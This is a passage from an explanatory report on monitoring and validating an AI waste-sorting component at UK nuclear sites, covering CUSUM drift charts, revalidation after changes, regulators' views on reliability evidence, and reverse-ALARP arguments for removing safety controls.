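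More data makes a change easier to see but takes longer to collect. Suppose crushed fittings rise from 10% of items to 15%. In a group of 100 items, that increase is 1.7 times the normal random variation (one standard deviation), which could easily be chance. In a group of 400, it is 3.3 times, which is hard to dismiss as chance. A line that sorts 200 items a week collects 100 in half a week and 400 in two weeks. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports the same trade-off in aerial and satellite images and notes that the computation also takes time.

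However, a change in inputs does not always affect the error rate. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) points out that methods that detect changed data can raise false alarms when the change is harmless. For example, a batch of fittings painted blue might look very unusual but still be easy to classify. Conversely, shielded ILW that looks like ordinary scrap may not trigger an input alert.

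### Disagreement between the AI component and the detector

If a gamma detector measures the whole accepted stream, each alarm contradicts the AI component's classification of the item as LLW. Counting these alarms monitors misses more directly than tracking brightness does.

Suppose again that the AI component misses 100 of the example line's 500 ILW items, and the detector catches 95 of them. If the line sorts its 10,000 items over 50 working weeks, the detector makes about two catches a week. Chance alone would produce five or more catches in two or three of those weeks, so an operator who reacted to every such week would be responding to false alarms.

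A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small excesses over several weeks instead. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) gives the formula for detecting an increase:

new total = max(0, old total + this week's count − normal count − allowance).

With a normal count of two and an allowance of one, the operators add each week's catches to the total and subtract three. They never let the total fall below zero, and they investigate when it reaches six. If the AI component's miss rate doubles to 40%, catches rise to about four a week. Such a period might look like this:

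| Week after the change | Catches | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 (alarm) |

If the total starts at zero and the catches are independent, the average delay in detecting a doubling of the miss rate is also six weeks. False alarms would then occur about once in eight years. Lowering the alarm level to four would cut the average delay to about four weeks but cause a false alarm roughly every 85 weeks. At the original level, a smaller rise in the miss rate, from 20% to 30%, would take about 19 weeks to detect.

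*KAISEN* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in 48 simulated runs on clinical risk models. Doubling the alarm threshold reduced the number of runs with a false alarm from 11 to 3. But it also reduced the number of runs in which the chart detected the change from 41 to 38, and raised the average detection delay from about 1.5 monitoring periods to 2.9. In *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025), simulated CUSUM charts also detected permanent changes quickly, with few false alarms.

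On the example line, a six-week delay does little harm as long as the detector measures every accepted item. The AI component would miss about 25 ILW items in that time, and the detector would fail to catch one or two of them. If the detector measured only one accepted item in ten, the same chart would take more than a year to raise the alarm, and over 200 ILW items would get through before it did.

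A good AI component also makes a change harder to detect. If the component misses only 1% of ILW, the detector catches about five items a year. The chart would then take about two and a half years to detect a doubling of the miss rate, although the doubling would involve only ten misses a year.

The chart tracks errors that a later control has caught. A single ILW item found after the last control is enough to trigger a reversal.

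### When the chart gives the wrong impression

A fall in catches can mean that the AI component has improved or that the detector has stopped working. With a fault like the one at Sellafield, the detector might catch nothing, and the total would stay at zero. Operators therefore need a second chart to detect decreases. On a line that normally has two catches a week, three weeks with none would happen by chance in only about one in 400 three-week periods.

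A rise in catches is also ambiguous. If the next part of the vault contains twice as much ILW, catches will double even if the AI component's miss rate stays the same. If it contains more steel boxes, both the AI component and the detector may miss them, so misconsignments can rise much faster than catches.

Seeded test items help show whether a change in performance comes from the sorting system or the waste. Suppose operators run the same 50 ILW test pieces, some of them shielded, through the line every month. If the line starts missing pieces it used to catch, something in the equipment or the model has changed. If the test results stay the same while the line catches twice as much ILW in routine waste, the waste has probably changed.

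The 2023 report by ONR and the Environment Agency recommends monitoring the AI component with a different kind of system, which could put the component into a safe state if its performance leaves the approved range. It suggests, for example, looking for more waste, or more radioactive waste, than expected. On a sorting line, an unexpected rise in the total radioactivity of the LLW containers could reveal many small errors, though probably not a single shielded source.

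### Which earlier evidence survives a change

ONR's 2026 report warns that both planned and unplanned changes can invalidate earlier evidence, but accepts that not every change requires complete revalidation. It recommends a proportionate assessment of whether a change affects the inputs, data quality, the model's behaviour or later safety functions. It does not sort particular changes into categories.

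Pathologists use AI to examine tissue on microscope slides. *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* treats a new model of slide scanner as a major change that requires comprehensive revalidation. A smaller comparison may be enough for a replacement scanner of the same model. A sorting site could apply the same principle.

| Change | Earlier evidence about errors | Work needed |
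|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | No longer valid for the AI component | New trial with fresh items |
| Different camera model | No longer valid for the AI component until shown otherwise | New trial, including seeded items |
| Waste from another vault | Does not establish the miss rate there | Full checks and a new trial |
| Same camera model, new lamp or repaired arm | Valid if results match | Same test items before and after |
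| Updated detector software | Valid for the AI component but not for the detector | Calibration and test sources across the full range |
| Different threshold | Stored scores show the likely effect | Confirmation on fresh items |
| New office printer or repainted store | Still valid | None |

The Mayo Clinic's renamed scans show why a site should be cautious about putting a change in the last row. A seemingly harmless change to the scans' descriptions affected which images reached the algorithm. If there is any doubt, a site can send one test item through the whole line with very little effort.

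For a partial revalidation, the guide recommends processing the same slides on the old and new equipment and comparing the final results. A sorting site could photograph 300 ILW test pieces with both the old camera and its replacement. If the new images cause no additional misses, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 1% on the share of such items that the AI component would miss because of the change.

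When performance falls, engineers should find out why before they retrain the model. *High Time for Pathology AI* also treats retraining as one option after an investigation, and recommends a plan for going back to the previous version. If the cause is a dirty camera window, cleaning it may restore performance and leave most of the earlier evidence valid. Retraining the model to cope with the dirt would mean starting a new trial, and the retrained model might not suit the conditions if someone later cleaned the window.

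### Moving to another vault

The two sandbox reports differ slightly on what can carry over to new waste. In 2023 ONR and the Environment Agency advised operators to assume that existing training data is inadequate for a new operation unless they can demonstrate otherwise. In its 2026 report, ONR also requires revalidation but adds that general lessons from one application could speed up the next. It expects less to carry over if the new application relies more heavily on AI.

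As with the heaps of mock-up waste, even a locked model's overall miss rate depends on the mix of items. If it misses 2% of intact ILW fittings and 20% of crushed ones, its miss rate is 3.8% in a vault where a tenth of the fittings are crushed and 11% where half are.

An operator who has a miss rate for each type can make this calculation before moving the machine. The forecast is useful only if the records of the second vault are accurate and its fittings are no dirtier or harder to recognise than those in the first. It also leaves out any type of item that was not in the first vault.

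Some evidence is easier to reuse. Measurements of how much a given thickness of steel reduces the detector's reading should still apply if the detector and the radioactive material are the same. The site can also reuse its test pieces, its list of items that the AI component tends to confuse, and what it has learned about which repairs affect the images. These should make the second trial quicker to plan.

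## What regulators and safety experts will accept as evidence

Even with a low measured error rate, a site must justify dropping a control in its safety case, and regulators may challenge the change. In 2023 two UK regulators, ONR and the Environment Agency, reported that nobody could yet put a reliability figure on an AI component. In 2026, however, ONR suggested that operators could measure the component's errors in early operation and use the results to set, and later relax, their controls.

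### Whose opinions these are

Both accounts come from workshops. For the 2023 sandbox, a panel from industry and universities chose two applications of AI, one that helps engineers decide which parts of a plant to inspect and one that moves robot arms inside a glovebox (a sealed cabinet for handling radioactive material). Neither application sorted waste. Regulators, site operators and researchers discussed each in turn, and found that groups of about 15 worked best. Adelard, a safety consultancy that is part of NCC Group, drafted mock safety cases for them to debate, and an industry forum paid for Adelard's work.

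The partners in 2026 included Sellafield, NRS, the company building Hinkley Point C, Rolls-Royce Submarines and the University of York. For each use case they held two-hour and half-day meetings online, then one-day workshops in person. ONR wrote up the results, and the partners had time for only limited comments.

Both reports state that they are not formal regulatory positions, and a separate ONR team would assess any real application. The findings are useful because they are the judgement of people who write and assess safety cases. However, the workshops tested no machines, and neither report records how many participants agreed with each finding. The 2026 project was also intended to accelerate the use of AI, so its participants had less reason to look for grounds to refuse it.

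These sources also share experts, so agreement among them should not count as several independent opinions. Adelard helped run the 2023 sandbox and wrote research for ONR in 2021 and 2026. Robin Bloomfield, first author of the 2021 study, also co-authored the bound on undiscovered software faults described earlier.

### Can anyone put a number on an AI component?

In 2023, the glovebox group thought that a reliability figure could not yet be given for an AI component and that giving one might encourage the wrong behaviour. It noted that earlier attempts to give AI a safety integrity level had failed. Engineers use these levels, which are bands of failure probability, to rate safety equipment. The lowest level covers equipment that fails between once in 10 and once in 100 demands. If ONR's 80% is the share of ILW items found, the sorting tool would miss one in five, which is too many for even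 the lowest level.

ONR and the Environment Agency said that where a failure could have significant consequences, the operator should assume the AI component has a failure probability of 1 until someone develops a way to assess its uncertainty.

The 2023 group was more lenient about robots. In UK practice, computer-based safety systems need two kinds of evidence, as NCC Group explains. The developers must show good practice at every stage, known as production excellence, and independent assessors must check the result. The 2023 group thought that a robot's record in industry, or "proven in use" data, might help show production excellence if the site claimed only modest reliability.

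Suppose an arm has worked in car factories for 20,000 hours without dropping anything. By the 3/n rule, it should drop something no more than about once in 6,700 hours of similar work. This record is useful evidence about its motors and gripper, but it doesn't show whether its AI component can recognise a corroded fitting.

The 2026 report lists numerical targets for AI components, such as finding 90% of weld defects, without objecting to them. This is less of a reversal than it looks, because a target or a trial result describes how a component performed under certain conditions. A safety case that relies on the figure makes the stronger claim that the component will keep performing that well.

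### Making the claim for the whole system

A site can partly reconcile the two positions by making its claim about the whole sorting system instead of the AI component. ONR and the Environment Agency recommended judging the whole system by its outputs, and suggested that an operator might qualify "the output rather than the process". On a sorting line, that would mean assaying the waste in the LLW container.

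If the AI component is assumed to always fail, the worst case is that it accepts all 500 of the example line's ILW items as LLW. A gamma detector that measures every accepted item and catches 95% of ILW then misses 25. This matches the earlier upper limit on the number of items that both devices could miss, because neither calculation assumes that the AI component catches any ILW.

The table compares this assumption with two more generous ones. It supposes that the detector catches 95% of whatever ILW it measures.

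| Assumption about the AI component | ILW items it accepts | Misconsigned if the detector measures every accepted item | Misconsigned if the detector measures one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 500 | 25 | about 450 |
| Misses 10% of ILW | 50 | 2.5 | about 45 |
| Misses 1% of ILW | 5 | 0.25 | about 4.5 |

If the detector measures everything, a site can accept the 2023 assumption, but for a 95% chance of no misconsignments, the controls after the AI component could let through only one ILW item in 10,000. A detector and a weighing station would have to be very good to achieve that, although engineers know how to test both.

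The reconciliation no longer works when the site wants to measure only one accepted item in ten. If the site has to assume that the AI component always fails, it must plan for about 450 misconsignments, and no trial result could justify the change. If it may rely on a measured miss rate of 1%, it plans for four or five.

Testing the complete line does not show how reliable it would be without the detector. Suppose operators send 2,995 seeded ILW items through the AI component and the detector, and none reaches the LLW container. The site can then claim a miss rate below 0.1% for the line, at least for items like the seeded ones. If the site removes the detector, any claim about the line becomes a claim about the AI component alone.

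Measured error rates can support dropping a control that other non-AI controls have made unnecessary. For example, a site might end human review of images if the detector and the weighing station catch everything the reviewers catch. On the 2023 view, measured rates cannot support dropping the last barrier that does not depend on AI.

The assumption of certain failure applies only where the consequences are significant, so a site could, for example, rely on a measured miss rate for steel fittings just above the activity limit but assume failure for strong sealed sources. As with limits on item types, something other than the AI component would have to separate the two kinds of waste. Good records of what went into a vault might be enough.

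A site that does not rely on its AI component for safety still has to measure the component's performance to show that it is worth using. NCC Group points out that if a system is safe whatever its AI component does, it would be equally safe with a random number generator in its place.

### The three regulators' principles

In September 2024 the nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the United States published a joint paper on AI, which they state is neither a set of requirements nor guidance (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024). According to ONR's *New paper's international considerations for AI in the nuclear sector* (2024), this was the first time regulators from different countries had worked together on principles for AI in the nuclear sector.

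The paper classifies uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how much the AI does without people. A site can increase both by removing controls. Ending human review gives the AI more autonomy, and removing the gamma detector makes the AI's failures more serious. A sorting line could therefore move from the least to the most worrying part of the classification without any change to its software.

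The three regulators also warn, in a passage that NCC Group reproduces, that people who supervise AI may become complacent. They suggest conventional software or better training as safeguards.

The paper, as quoted in World Nuclear News' *Guidelines drawn up for AI use in nuclear sector*, also describes two possible benefits of AI. AI could do work in hazardous areas, which would reduce the risk to workers, and engineers could "dynamically retrain" it to improve it quickly. The second idea is hard to reconcile with the 2023 sandbox, whose participants wanted models locked.

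### Adelard's doubts

ONR commissioned two studies from Adelard, both finished in March 2026. In the first, NCC Group concludes that an AI component cannot currently match the reliability of conventional software. Engineers test conventional software at the edges of its input range because its behaviour in between is predictable. An AI component can classify two similar images correctly and fail on a third that lies between them, so correct answers on tested images do not prove that it will handle untested ones.

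This is a good argument against claiming that the component is right about every possible image, but a weaker one against claiming an average miss rate. The 3/n rule needs a random sample of the waste, but it works however erratic the component is from one image to the next. NCC Group itself considers it more practical to treat an AI component's failures as random. A statistical claim is weakest when items are clustered, when some kinds of item are rare, and when the waste changes.

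NCC Group describes three arguments that a site could make for using an AI component:

- Its failures do no harm. This would be true of a trial in which every item went to the ILW store whatever the AI component called it.
- Its failures could do harm, but other parts of the system prevent it. This is the argument for a line whose detector measures all the accepted waste.
- Its failures could do harm, but using it prevents more. A site might say that missorted items are a smaller risk than having workers sort the vault by hand.

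A site that removed its last non-AI barrier would have only the third argument left, and that argument would be hard to make because workers are spared hand sorting whether or not the line has a detector. The site would have to show that the detector itself caused a problem, perhaps because workers had to enter a radioactive area to maintain it.

The second study, Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), recommends starting with AI that has little effect on safety. It would then move to systems whose failures conventional equipment can catch, and then to systems whose failures are hard to catch but not very serious. AI whose failure would be serious comes last, and Adelard thinks it may not be feasible in some of those applications.

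Adelard also rates risk by whether anyone would notice a failure. If failures are not detectable, the rating rises from low to medium for equipment with a minor effect on safety, and from medium to high for equipment with a significant effect. Adelard devised these ratings for plant control systems, so they fit waste sorting only roughly. But removing the detector would make missed ILW harder to notice, which would raise the rating even if the AI component worked as before.

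The ratings don't account for how often failures happen, because Adelard thinks this may be hard to determine for AI, for example when inputs are unlike the training data. Adelard still lists what operators can claim from operating experience as a research topic. The 2026 sandbox, by contrast, expects early operation to supply that evidence.

In its summary of the research, ONR says that nobody has yet found a suitable way to assure safety where an AI failure would have significant consequences. It now sees signs, however, that good system design may make some applications safe enough. An applicant therefore seems likely to find it easier to satisfy ONR with a mediocre AI component and strong independent barriers than with an excellent AI component and no such barriers.

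### Who authorises a reduction

A nuclear site in England needs a licence from ONR and an environmental permit from the Environment Agency, and reducing checks on waste can affect both. The two regulators pair Licence Condition 22 with permit condition 4.3.5 for modifications to existing plant and experiments on it, and Licence Condition 24 with permit condition 1.1.1a for operating instructions. A site that wanted to assay fewer items might have to change both the detector's settings and its operators' written instructions.

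Under Licence Condition 22, the site classifies each proposed change by its importance for safety and documents why the change is safe. Where appropriate, it divides the change into stages, and ONR can require its consent before a stage begins. This suits a gradual reduction in assays. The site could treat the move from 100% to 50% as one stage and the move to 20% as the next, and specify beforehand the evidence each would need.

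The mock safety cases used in both sandboxes offer a way to organise that evidence. The site has to show that it has defined the system's requirements well enough, that the system meets them now and that it will keep meeting them. For a cut in assays, the requirement might be a limit on intermediate-level waste in the low-level waste stream. The trial would show whether the line meets that limit now. The minimum check rate and the reversal triggers would support the claim that it will keep meeting the limit, which is the claim most likely to fail if the site cuts its checks too far.

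The supplier cannot take this decision for the site. *Ways of working*, from the UK's energy department (DESNZ), restates the principle that those who create risks are responsible for managing them. ONR likewise says that legal accountability stays with the dutyholder, whatever it delegates to a contractor. It warns that suppliers may be reluctant to share training data or performance figures because of intellectual property concerns. At Oldbury, NRS would need staff who could question ARCTEC's evidence, and a contract that gave them access to it.

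### Reverse ALARP

The legal test for dropping a safety control comes from the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". ONR expects dutyholders to show in their safety cases that they have met this duty for nuclear risks. People usually apply the test when deciding whether to add a safeguard. A site that uses it to justify removing one is making a reverse ALARP argument, claiming that the control's cost is now grossly disproportionate to the risk it prevents.

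British safety regulators have generally been wary of arguments that use a duty to reduce risk to justify letting risk rise. Removing a control that no longer catches anything, however, leaves the risk unchanged. The 2026 sandbox's phrase "unnecessarily onerous" could cover both cases. An operator should say which one it means, because the two need different evidence.

Suppose a reviewer who looks at images of accepted items costs £100,000 a year, and the site values each misconsignment prevented at £200,000, including any harm to people (both figures are invented). If the reviewer catches two ILW items a year that every other control would miss, the review is worth £400,000 a year and should stay. If the reviewer catches only one every ten years, the review is worth £20,000 a year and costs five times that. The law does not fix the multiple at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate,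 so a site that used a factor of three could stop the review, but one that used a factor of ten could not.

The evidence for this calculation is hard to obtain. If the reviewer catches nothing useful in a year, the true rate could still be as high as three catches a year, which would make the review worth £600,000. To show at 95% confidence that the review costs more than three times its value, the site would have to show that the reviewer makes fewer than one useful catch every six years on average, which would take 18 years without a catch. Seeding the waste with items known to defeat the detector could give an answer much sooner, provided the site also knew how many such items the waste normally contains.

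ONR's guide for its inspectors on these judgements, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, has appendices on cost-benefit analysis and on comparing options. *Examples of ALARA/ALARP in the UK nuclear sector* (Croft, 2021) lists some principles from an earlier version: whether the operator can afford a measure should not be a factor, operators should discuss the options they rejected, and higher risks need a more rigorous case. A site that wants to stop assays should therefore explain why it did not choose a cheaper assay or a smaller cut in assays.

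Croft also notes that existing and new plant can be treated differently. One reason is that money already spent cannot be recovered. If a detector cost £2 million to install and costs £50,000 a year to run, a site deciding whether to keep it should count only the running cost, so the detector may be well worth keeping even if it would not be worth buying today.

### The case against excessive caution

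The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which reviewed UK nuclear regulation for the government, published its final report in November 2025. An article on radiation protection in Nuclear Engineering International quotes a UK report, apparently the Taskforce's, as calling the application of ALARP "overly stringent". According to the quoted report, ALARP sometimes leads to demands for ever lower risks even when the benefits are negligible, and the nuclear sector often reduces risk at one plant without considering the wider effects, including the risk of doing nothing. ONR says the government accepted all 47 of the Taskforce's recommendations in March 2026, including one for a digital programme to increase the use of technologies such as AI.

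Early controls on waste sorting could easily become fixed requirements. ONR explains that regulators often judge compliance with the UK's goal-setting laws by comparison with good practice, and that good practice for AI is still emerging. If Oldbury starts with a detector reading, a human review and a full assay of every accepted item, and nothing goes wrong, inspectors may come to expect all three checks at Sellafield as good practice, even though nobody has shown that all three are necessary. Oldbury could reduce this risk by recording why it adopted each control and what result would make it unnecessary.

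Delay has its own risks because unsorted waste stays in an ageing vault. In a conference paper on how ONR regulates old nuclear facilities, McFadden describes accepting more risk in the short term to remove a larger hazard in the long term. The operator must still keep the short-term risk as low as reasonably practicable.

Controls can also harm the people who carry them out. Suppose workers assay 10,000 accepted items a year by hand and receive 1 microsievert from each. Their combined dose is 10 millisieverts, half the annual legal limit for one worker. If the assays find ten ILW items that would each have given someone at the disposal site 0.1 millisieverts, they prevent only 1 millisievert and do more harm than good. But if one of the ten is a strong source that would have given someone 50 millisieverts, the assays prevent about five times the dose they cause. The site could also keep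 the check but spare the workers by having a machine do the measuring.

Cheap checks cost little compared with the savings from sorting, which weakens the argument for removing them on cost grounds. With the earlier invented figures, measuring 9,410 accepted items at £20 each costs about £188,000. Sending 9,310 LLW items to the cheaper route saves £2,000 each, or £18.6 million, so the readings use up about 1% of the saving. A check that slows the line is much more expensive. If full assay halved the number of items sorted in a year, it would postpone more than £9 million of savings and leave thousands of items in the vault. The operator would then have a strong reason to look for a faster instrument or, once the evidence supports it, to assay fewer items.

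The reforms do not lower the standard sites must meet. The energy department, ONR, the Environment Agency and industry have agreed nine principles for applying ALARP and BAT. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK reforms nuclear regulation* says one of them is to keep an open mind about how operators demonstrate compliance, since several methods may be valid. That could help a site that relies on seeded trials instead of long experience. But DESNZ's *Nuclear industry* says the guidance does not change the relevant legal duties.

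ONR's existing approach also allows a wider view of risk than the complaint suggests. ONR says a dutyholder may consider risks over the whole life of a plant and related risks at other plants. For a sorting site, the related risks include those to workers who receive its LLW. A site that cut its assays would keep the saving and pass some of the risk to those workers, so the wider view could be as much a reason to keep a check as to remove one.

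The Taskforce's complaint is strongest where a control's benefit really is negligible. Even then, the courts may treat small risks more strictly than a cost-benefit calculation would justify, as one did when it fined Sellafield over the Lillyhall bags.
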